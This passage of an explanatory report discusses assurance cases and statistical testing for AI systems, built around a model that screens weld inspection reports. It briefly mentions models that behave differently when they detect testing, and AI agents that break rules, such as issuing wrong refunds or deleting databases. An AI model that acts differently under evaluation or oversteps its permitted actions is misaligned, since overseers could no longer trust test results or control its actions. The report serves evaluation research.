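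Staff may make the same assumption about a language model that has screened reports for a year without a known miss, and write the next version of the case to explain a success they already believe in. That record may be weak evidence, because a missed defect report leaves little trace until the weld fails or someone inspects it again.

Some AI safety researchers raise similar objections. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that asking people to argue for safety can reward motivated reasoning. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair account of good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under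 commercial pressure will follow it. The Nimrod case came from an industry that had used safety cases for years.

Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in the same discussion of priorities, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. His example is a problem rare enough for evaluations to miss but common enough to occur in deployment. An engineer who must write down the step from T3 to the top claim is more likely to notice this possibility than one who reads only a test score.

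It remains uncertain how well safety cases work in general. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that they work as a regulatory approach. They write that, in practice, industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound and not because anyone has conclusively shown that it is useful.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

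Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the whole argument. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for the claim, s against it and a constant W, usually 2:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

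disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between true and false gives an expected probability of 0.9. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.81. For nine such claims, the number in the weld tree, the probability that all hold is about 0.39.

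These numbers depend heavily on how the author arranges the case. If the author merged the nine claims into one and pooled their 72 pieces of evidence, the same formula would give about 0.99. A careful author wouldn't do this, because evidence about labels is not evidence about the runtime monitor, but the formula allows it. The formula also doesn't specify whether an engineer's signed review counts as one piece of evidence or ten.

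Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined earlier proposals of this kind in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Herd and colleagues developed their method later, so the NASA counterexamples do not test it, but their demonstration also uses a simple example. A regulator would have little reason to accept the final number as a measured probability.

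Two parts of their method are useful even without the numbers. First, they treat an assumption as a condition on the claim, so T3 becomes "the miss rate is at most 1%, given that the sample is fair", and every higher claim that depends on T3 keeps that condition. Second, they require a separate justification for each step from evidence to claim. In the weld tree, someone would have to defend the third column of the table as carefully as the second.

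### Defeaters and independent review

A reviewer can counter confirmation bias by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case. In the weld case, the reviewer could doubt the claim because the model cleared a report of a cracked bracket last month. The reviewer could doubt the evidence if the engineers saw the model's answers before labelling the test reports. The reviewer could also doubt that the evidence supports the claim, because the tests covered only steel and the company has begun welding aluminium.

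Eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, builds the whole case this way. The author lists the doubts about every claim, piece of evidence and inference, then tries to eliminate each one. The company could answer the doubt about labels by having new engineers label the reports without seeing the answers. It could answer the doubt about aluminium by testing aluminium reports or sending them all to an engineer. Any doubt it cannot remove stays in the case for the decision-maker to see.

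The method expresses confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, such as seven out of nine. This is less misleading than a calculated probability, but it can still mislead, because one of the two remaining doubts might be enough to invalidate the case. An author can also reach nine out of nine by failing to think of a tenth doubt.

That is a good reason to have someone else look for the doubts. A more radical proposal is a separate "risk case" in which the author argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues report that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Defeaters keep the opposing argument inside the assurance case, where the author has to answer it.

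There is little direct evidence that defeaters or eliminative argumentation lead to better decisions. The support comes mainly from worked examples and from the plausible idea that people find more faults when asked to look for them. Independent review has a mixed record. The British offshore inspectors found sites in worse condition than their safety cases suggested, which they could not have learned from the documents alone. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without properly checking the work.

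A reviewer of the weld case should therefore have access to more than the finished argument. The reviewer could choose a random sample of cleared reports, have an inspector reinspect the welds, and compare the results with the claimed miss rate. The sample might have to be large because defects are rare among cleared reports, but this check does not depend on the company's labels or on what the company says about itself.

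### Where does the system end?

Long (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers begin a case by drawing a system boundary around the things they are responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss some risks, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They also define the conditions in which the system should be safe, usually considering intended use more than deliberate attack.

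Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues that applying these steps to highly capable AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are. The system boundary might cause trouble because an AI agent that can write programs, open accounts and instruct other agents may bring new things into the system after the engineers have drawn it. The agent's operating conditions are also hard to list in advance if its actions can change them.

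Most of this does not apply to the weld model, which has no tools, keeps no memory between reports, and can produce only "flag" or "clear" and a short justification. The company can identify what it controls without a theory of agency. It can put the model, prompt, fixed check, runtime monitor and engineers' reading procedure inside the boundary. The inspectors and the welds stay outside it.

The boundary still has weak points. The model may run on the provider's servers, where the company can neither inspect it nor prevent changes to it. Inspectors may also change their wording if flagged reports delay a job. An inspector under pressure could learn to call a crack "a slight surface mark", and reports would gradually become less like those in the tests. This behavior falls somewhere between intended use and an attack. To account for it, the company should include mildly worded defects in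 its tests and compare some cleared reports with the welds themselves.

The answer would change if the company also let the model search maintenance records, message inspectors and close repair orders. The model would then affect records and people that the case now treats as its surroundings, so the company would have to redraw the boundary and look for new hazards. The 1% miss rate on isolated reports would cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

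## What must an evaluation harness measure?

The weld company can claim that its model misses at most 1% of defect reports only if it has counted the misses correctly. The evaluation harness (the test items, scoring rules and software) counts them.

For an assurance case, the company needs to know the model's average accuracy, whether it fails on the same reports every time, whether rewording a report changes its answer, and how serious its failures are. The company also has to measure errors in the scoring, because these can be as large as the failure rate it is trying to estimate.

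### One test item, 35 runs

Suppose item 212 in the company's test set reads: "Linear indication approx. 4 mm at toe of weld B7, profile otherwise good." Two engineers have independently labelled it a defect needing action. Its version number changes if anyone corrects the text or the label. Without version numbers, the company might not be able to tell whether a rise in the miss rate from 0.8% in March to 1.1% in June reflected worse performance or only a change in the test.

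The harness loads a fixed configuration, including the model version, prompt and sampling settings. The configuration should also name the company that serves the model. Providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For example, one provider might store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or accept shorter inputs.

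The harness then runs the original report and five rewordings, which an engineer has checked for meaning, five times each. It also tests what happens when something breaks. For an AI agent that uses tools, the harness would make some tool calls time out or return garbled data. The weld model has no tools, but the software that sends it reports can fail, so the harness cuts item 212 off after "approx." and runs that version five times. An engineer should see any incomplete report, so the right answer is still "flag".

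| Version of item 212 | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 5 | 5 |
| Four of the rewordings | 20 | 20 |
| Rewording with "thin line" for "linear indication" | 5 | 0 |
| Cut off after "approx." | 5 | 3 |

A test that ran the original once would have recorded a pass. These 35 runs show that the model misreads one phrase every time and handles a fault unpredictably.

The scorer here can be a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the engineers' label. It also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for replies that are neither "flag" nor "clear". If the working system sends reports with such replies to an engineer, the scorer can treat them as flagged, but it should also count them separately. A harness that silently dropped them could hide a fault that sends hundreds of extra reports to the engineers.

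Finally, the harness logs every input, output and score. The International Network advises evaluators to keep these full logs rather than summary figures alone, and to tag each run as debugging, development or final testing. Tagging makes it harder to run the final test three times and report only the best result. Evaluators should also read the logs of failed runs. A mistaken "clear" might come from a misread phrase or from a bug that sent the model an empty report, and the two need different fixes. Engineers can then turn these failures into regression tests.

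### Consistency and repeated success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for AI agents, grouped under four headings. The Princeton University researchers drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions, order of actions and resources used across repeated runs of the same task |
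| Robustness | Success rates with and without tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a set rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of runs in which the agent passes a given task, then:

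outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent passes it in every run or fails it in every run, because the score is designed to measure repeatability separately from ability. At a pass probability of p = 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. At p = 0.5 it is 0, because the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Suppose two agents each average 90% accuracy on 100 tasks. Agent A always passes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, so its consistency is 1. Agent B passes each task 90% of the time, so its consistency is 0.64. A company could learn which ten tasks not to give agent A, but agent B could fail any of the 100.

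The difference grows when an agent has to repeat a task. If runs are independent, agent B passes a given task eight times running with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers call the share of tasks passed in all k runs pass^k, and the share passed in at least one of them pass@k. With eight runs, agent A scores 90% on both measures. Agent B scores 43% on pass^8 and almost 100% on pass@8, so a developer who published only pass@8 could make it look nearly perfect. Pass@k is a fair measure when something can reliably pick out the successful attempt, such as a test suite for code, but pass^k is more informative when every run has consequences.

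The formula should be used with care when there are few runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% on a task will pass all five runs more than half the time, and the task will then score 1. With five runs per task, the average score would be about 0.71 for agent B and 0.2 for an agent that passed each task half the time.

Consistency is also a poor guide at the low failure rates that the weld company needs. Five misses among 500 defect reports could come from five reports that the model always misses, giving a consistency of 1, or from all 500 reports if it misses each one 1% of the time, giving 0.96. The scores are almost the same, but running the model again would catch none of the misses in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. The company would do better to publish the number of reports missed in every run and the number missed in only some.

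### Robustness, predictability and bounded harm

To calculate robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under changed conditions by the normal success rate and cap the result at 1. An agent that passes 80% of tasks as written and 60% when reworded scores 0.75. When failures are rare, the score can stay close to 1 despite a serious increase in them. If rewording raised the weld model's miss rate from 1% to 3%, its success rate on defect reports would fall from 99% to 97%, and its robustness score would be 0.98. The company would miss three times as many defects, so its assurance case should give the miss rates themselves.

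Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always reported 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. A third metric, based on the Brier score, combines the two parts by subtracting the average squared gap between confidence and result from 1. That agent still scores 0.84 out of 1, so a company that wants to send doubtful reports to an engineer should look at discrimination separately.

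The safety metrics are meant to show whether harm stays within bounds when the agent fails. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. In each of the other tasks, the evaluator gives the worst breach a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. To get the safety score, the evaluator multiplies the share of tasks with a breach by the average weight for those tasks, then subtracts the result from 1.

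Agents with very different records can get the same score. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity breach in 4%. If the severe breach is a deleted customer database, few companies would regard the two agents as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. The same reasoning supports reporting the number of breaches at each severity level.

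### What the Princeton study found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to models released later in 2026.

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every original task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

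Consistency was low in every model. Agents often failed on a repeat attempt at a task they had already solved, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but it may partly be because weak models fail hard tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent.

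Most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well. They had more trouble with reworded requests, though the effect varied substantially between models and the latest ones did modestly better. An agent might recover from a failed database call but have trouble when "cancel my subscription" was reworded as "end my plan".

Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach, and severe breaches were rare.

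Overall, reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that developers need to work on reliability directly, because greater capability does not automatically improve it.

The finding is a good reason not to infer consistency from accuracy, but part of the gap between them probably comes from how they are defined. If a model's pass rate on a task rises from 0 to 50% and then to 90% over three releases, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 0.64, even though any user would prefer the last release. Temperature was also set to 0 only for models that allowed it. Reasoning models did not, so they ran at their default settings, which may have lowered the measured consistency of some newer models. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools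 on each.

### When the scorer is wrong

Code can score an answer of "flag" or "clear", but it cannot easily check whether the weld model's written justification describes the defect accurately. Evaluators often give this check to another language model, called a model judge. The judge also makes mistakes, which may not be visible in the total score.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 justifications are bad. The judge misses half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 100 of the 200 bad justifications and 98 of the 9,800 good ones, 198 in all. The reported failure rate is 1.98%, very close to the true 2%. But about half of the flags are false, and 100 bad justifications pass. An engineer who used the flagged cases to improve the prompt would spend about half their time on good justifications.

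The totals agree only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel at a failure rate close to 2%. With the same judge and other failure rates, they would not:

| True failure rate | Bad justifications flagged | Good justifications flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | about 100 | about 1.2% |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 1.98% |
| 6% | 300 | 94 | 3.94% |

If the company cut bad justifications by three-quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, the rate the judge reports would fall by only a little more than a third. Overall accuracy is as misleading for the judge as for the weld model, because a judge that approved everything would also be right 98% of the time.

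An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (1.98% − 1%) / (50% − 1%), or 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-positive rate can change the result substantially. If the judge really flagged 1.5% of good justifications instead of 1%, the same reported rate would correspond to a true rate of about 1%. The formula also cannot identify the 100 bad justifications that passed.

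The International Network recommends checking a judge against human judgments on a representative sample. The advice is sound, but a random sample of 200 justifications would contain only about four bad ones, too few to estimate the share the judge misses. The company could instead have engineers read all 198 flagged justifications and a random 1,000 of the rest. They would find about 100 real failures among the flagged justifications and ten in the random sample, which would suggest that the judge had passed roughly 100 failures in total.

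The network also suggests either measuring how often several judges agree or using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method. The judge scores every output, people score a random sample, and the evaluator uses the differences between the two sets of scores on that sample to correct the judge's average. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, because two similar models may overlook the same mistakes. A fixed rule is usually the better scorer when outputs are simple enough for one, because it always gives the same output the same score.

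Human answer keys can be wrong too, and a wrong key makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. When they compared the two sets, agents were significantly more accurate on the clean one, and their predictability improved in almost every case.

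Such errors could decide whether the weld company's model passes. If 2% of the reports labelled as defects actually needed no action, a perfect model would clear them, but the harness would record a 2% miss rate and the model would fail a 1% target.

### Leaked and unrepresentative test items

A harness can score every answer correctly and still measure the wrong thing. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finds that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

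A common problem is contamination, in which test items or their answers reach the model before the test. A model trained on web pages that include a public benchmark may remember the answers. An agent with internet access can also look them up during the test. Keeping the items private reduces the risk. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers never see. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

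The weld company's reports are private, but its own staff could contaminate the test by rewriting the prompt to fix misses on particular items. The International Network calls tuning a system on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests two to five items for early experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap between the three sets. A company that is only adjusting a prompt may need few tuning items, and for a target as strict as 1%, it would probably do better to save most of its defect reports for the final test.

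Even uncontaminated test items may not reflect the mix of reports the model will receive in use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends building a representative dataset and analysing the errors as well as the score. Automated scoring adds another bias, because it encourages evaluators to choose questions that software can mark easily. Testing whether the weld model gives the right one-word answer is simpler than testing whether its justification would alert a tired engineer, but the assurance case depends on both.

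Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested, so good test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

### What NIST's drafts ask of evaluators

NIST has published two drafts directly relevant to evaluation harnesses. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and the January draft appears to be the latest version.

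The draft asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results before they choose a benchmark. They should also record whether the benchmark measures that thing directly or only something related to it, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains. The test conditions should allow fair comparison between models and resemble real use at a reasonable cost. Evaluators should take particular care over internet access, and they should report the statistical uncertainty of their results and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. (A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the statistics.)

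For the weld model, this would rule out a claim such as "99% accurate at reading inspection reports". The company would have to state what share of defect reports the model missed, which configuration was tested, which sites and dates the reports came from, and the margin of error.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on an earlier version of the reliability study with 14 models, welcomes the draft but argues that it focuses too much on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs, reworded inputs and deliberate faults to be basic requirements. They also note that the draft omits any comparison of a model's stated confidence with its results. Their case is strong for agents that act without supervision, and it also applies to the weld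 model, whose problem with "thin line" would not show up in a single run.

The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers AI systems of all kinds. NIST announced it in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and comments closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organisation designs its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, rather than working through a standard list of tests. It builds the assessment from "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure.

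Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. The weld company might carry them out as follows:

1. Articulate and organise: decide that the main concern is missed defects, and that the result will determine whether the model goes into use.
2. Define and construct: choose the miss rate as the main measure, write the rewordings, and plan a trial with engineers.
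3. Apply and measure: run the harness and the trial.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: ask what the results support, and which sites or kinds of weld the tests left out.

This flexibility lets a company choose easy tests and still follow the framework, so anyone relying on the result has to examine the choice of tests as well as the scores. According to Marks, the draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the weld company rewarded its staff for a low miss rate on the same test reports every year, they would have a reason to tune the prompt to those reports. Using fresh reports for each final test would make this harder. NIST also recommends combining several methods, including tests in real use.

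## How much testing supports a stated failure rate?

If the model flags all of 299 randomly chosen defect reports, the weld company can claim with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 1% of defect reports. The company needs 473 reports if its test plan allows one miss, and 628 if it allows two. A target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many reports. Testing alone can therefore support a modest target like the company's, but not aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

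All these figures depend on the assumptions that the tests are independent and that the test reports resemble those the model will receive in use. Either assumption can be false without the results showing it.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the model really misses 1% of defect reports. It flags one randomly chosen defect report with probability 0.99, two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and 299 in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is 0.0495. A model that missed 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than one time in 20. If the model does pass, the company can reject a miss rate that high at 95% confidence. For a failure rate p and n independent tests that all pass, the condition is:

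(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, give the number of tests for any confidence level c:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

At 95% confidence and a low failure rate, this comes to about 3 divided by p.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Tests needed, all passed | Years of weld defect reports, at 500 a year |
|---|---|---|
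| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 |

The company could collect enough reports for its own target in about seven months, or sooner if it has an archive. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 60 years, and its welders and inspectors would have changed long before then. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of clean reports needed from 299 to 459, which is a much smaller increase than the lower failure rate would require.

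The rule still holds when some reports are harder than others, because a random draw includes hard reports about as often as they occur. But the company has to fix the configuration before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues study software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. They set its threshold just high enough to catch every under-age person in the test set, then measure how many adults it stops unnecessarily. They warn that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. Tuning the weld prompt on the test reports has the same effect.

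### What a miss costs

If the model misses one of the 299 reports, the company can no longer reject a 1% miss rate. A model with that rate would produce no more than one miss in about 20% of such tests. To bring the figure back below 5%, the company needs 473 reports:

0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² ≈ 0.0498

The first term is the probability of no misses and the second is the probability of exactly one. Allowing two misses adds a third term and raises the number of reports needed to 628.

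| Misses allowed | Defect reports needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A bigger test may be worth the work because a good model is less likely to fail it. A model that missed only one defect report in 1,000 would be ten times better than the target requires, yet it would fail the 299-report test about a quarter of the time, compared with 3% for the 628-report test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% also meets the target, but it would probably fail each of the three tests.

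The company has to choose its plan in advance. Suppose it starts with 299 reports, extends the test to 473 if the model misses any, and extends it again to 628 if the model misses more than one. A model with a 1% miss rate would then pass about 9% of the time, nearly double the 5% the company says it accepts.

A measured failure rate that just meets the target does not show that the true rate meets it. With a 1% target, five misses in 500 reports is exactly on target, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.1%.

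### Ten runs of one report are not ten tests

Running the model ten times on each of the 299 reports would give the company weaker evidence than testing it once on each of 2,990 different reports, which would be almost enough for a claim of 1 in 1,000. If the model has flagged a report nine times, it will very probably flag it a tenth time, so the last run adds little information.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the number of results by a design effect, which depends on the number of runs per report, m, and the within-report correlation, ρ. The correlation is 0 if two runs on the same report agree no more than runs on different reports do, and 1 if they always agree. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.8:

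design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2

effective number of tests = 2,990 / 8.2 ≈ 365

If all 2,990 runs were correct, the company could claim a miss rate of at most about 0.8%. Counting every run as an independent test would have given 0.1%. More runs would barely lower the 0.8% limit, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much evidence as about 374 independent tests.

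This is an approximation, because statisticians derived the design effect for the precision of an average, and it doesn't give the exact probability of seeing no misses. The company also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, so it would have to take the 0.8 from earlier tests in which the model missed some reports. The safest course is to count different reports, which gives 299.

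Different reports can be related too. Suppose all 299 came from 13 of the company's many inspectors, 23 from each, and reports by the same inspector had a correlation of 0.05. The design effect would be 2.1, so the reports would provide only as much information as about 142 independent ones. A clean result would then support a limit of about 2.1%, which misses the target. Drawing reports at random from all the inspectors avoids this.

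### Accuracy on these items, or on all items like them

Repeated runs are much more useful if the company only wants to know how the model performs on those 299 reports. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The weld company needs to know the generalised accuracy, because nobody will send the model the same 299 reports again.

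The two differ in how uncertain they are. Results vary between items, because some are harder, and within items, because the model may answer the same one differently on different runs. In the simplest case, with n items and m runs of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is:

variance = (between-item variance / n) + (within-item variance / (n × m))

For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the first term (the variance between items) disappears, and ten runs cut the remaining variance to a tenth. For generalised accuracy, the first term stays, and only new items can reduce it. A within-report correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance lies between reports. Ten runs per report then reduce the total variance from 1 to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, the same modest gain as increasing the number of reports from 299 to 365.

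Evaluators often calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this margin is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalised accuracy, though more runs per item can narrow it. Two AI models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy is the relevant comparison for a buyer who wants to know which model will do better on new questions.

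Keller and colleagues recommend considering a third method, the generalised linear mixed model. It estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals capability minus difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. If these extra assumptions are right, the margins are narrower. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

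The researchers tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Scores on the table problems varied more from question to question, but the models answered each question more consistently each time they were asked. An evaluator would therefore learn more by rerunning the logic problems than the table problems.

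On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. The weld company should therefore be cautious about letting engineers choose the "hard" reports for its test.

The mixed model is probably less useful for the weld target than for these benchmarks. At 83% accuracy there are plenty of wrong answers to analyse, but at a 1% miss rate the company might have two or three misses. The estimate would then depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. Counting separate reports is cruder, but it needs fewer assumptions.

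### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the company knew before the test. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate given earlier evidence, and updates it as results arrive. Few people could justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor makes only a few statements, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000". The assessor then reports the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those statements could give.

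*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the method to examine the assumption that test runs are independent. In one example, an assessor already has some confidence that a program's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the program then completes 100,000 runs without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, they can be 99% confident that the rate is below about 4.7 in 100,000. If they allow a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to one failure in ten runs, which is about 2,000 times higher.

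Such a small doubt can do so much damage because, in the extreme case, the program either passes every run or fails every run. If the chance that it fails every run is one in ten, it passes all 100,000 runs with probability 0.9. A program that fails independently, on average once in 100,000 runs, passes them all with probability only 0.37. A clean record is therefore more likely from the all-or-nothing program than from the one with rare, independent failures.

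More clean runs make this worse. After 200,000, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.14. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that an assessor's conservative confidence can rise at first and then fall towards zero as clean tests accumulate. This does not happen if the program might be free of faults, but nobody could seriously claim that about a language model.

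The result reflects a familiar worry that all the tests might have been easy, or that a scoring fault might have recorded failures as passes. If a bug made the weld harness record every reply as "flag", the model would pass every test, whether there were 299 or 29,956. The company can check for such a bug by feeding the harness some wrong answers and confirming that it records them as failures. In Salako and Zhao's calculations, a few real failures can also help, because they show that the results are not all-or-nothing. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after much more testing.

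The bound of one in ten is a worst case, not an estimate of how often the program fails, and it depends on a 0.35% doubt that nobody could measure precisely. The example is still a good reason to check the harness before running more tests.

A failure during testing also increases the number of tests needed in Bayesian calculations. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much testing it takes to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 tests if none fails, and 9,229 in total if one does. With one set of deliberately weak prior beliefs, the conservative method requires 40,440 tests if none fails and 62,567 if one does.

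In the simpler calculation, where all failure rates are equally likely at the start, the expected failure rate after n tests with f failures is (f + 1) / (n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the assessor has to roughly double the total number of tests to get back to the same rate. In the conservative version, a failure also makes the very low rates the assessor had hoped for less likely, since a program that good would hardly ever fail.

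Sometimes no amount of further testing is enough after a failure. If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, good and bad, the least favourable prior puts the good range's whole probability on a rate of exactly zero. One failure rules out that rate, and the remaining probability can all be on a program that almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result reflects how little the assessor had committed to, rather than excessive caution. To recover from a failure, the assessor needs prior evidence that the program is very reliable but not perfect.

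They also cite a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright. After fixing a fault, a team could restart the count from zero, but it is more conservative to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing. This suits the weld model well, because a new line in the prompt may fix one miss and cause another.

### The billion-hour limit

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

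The zero-failure rule requires about three billion hours without a failure to show that rate at 95% confidence, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. An assessor with no prior knowledge who has seen a billion hours without a failure can expect only an even chance of another billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that a tester running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

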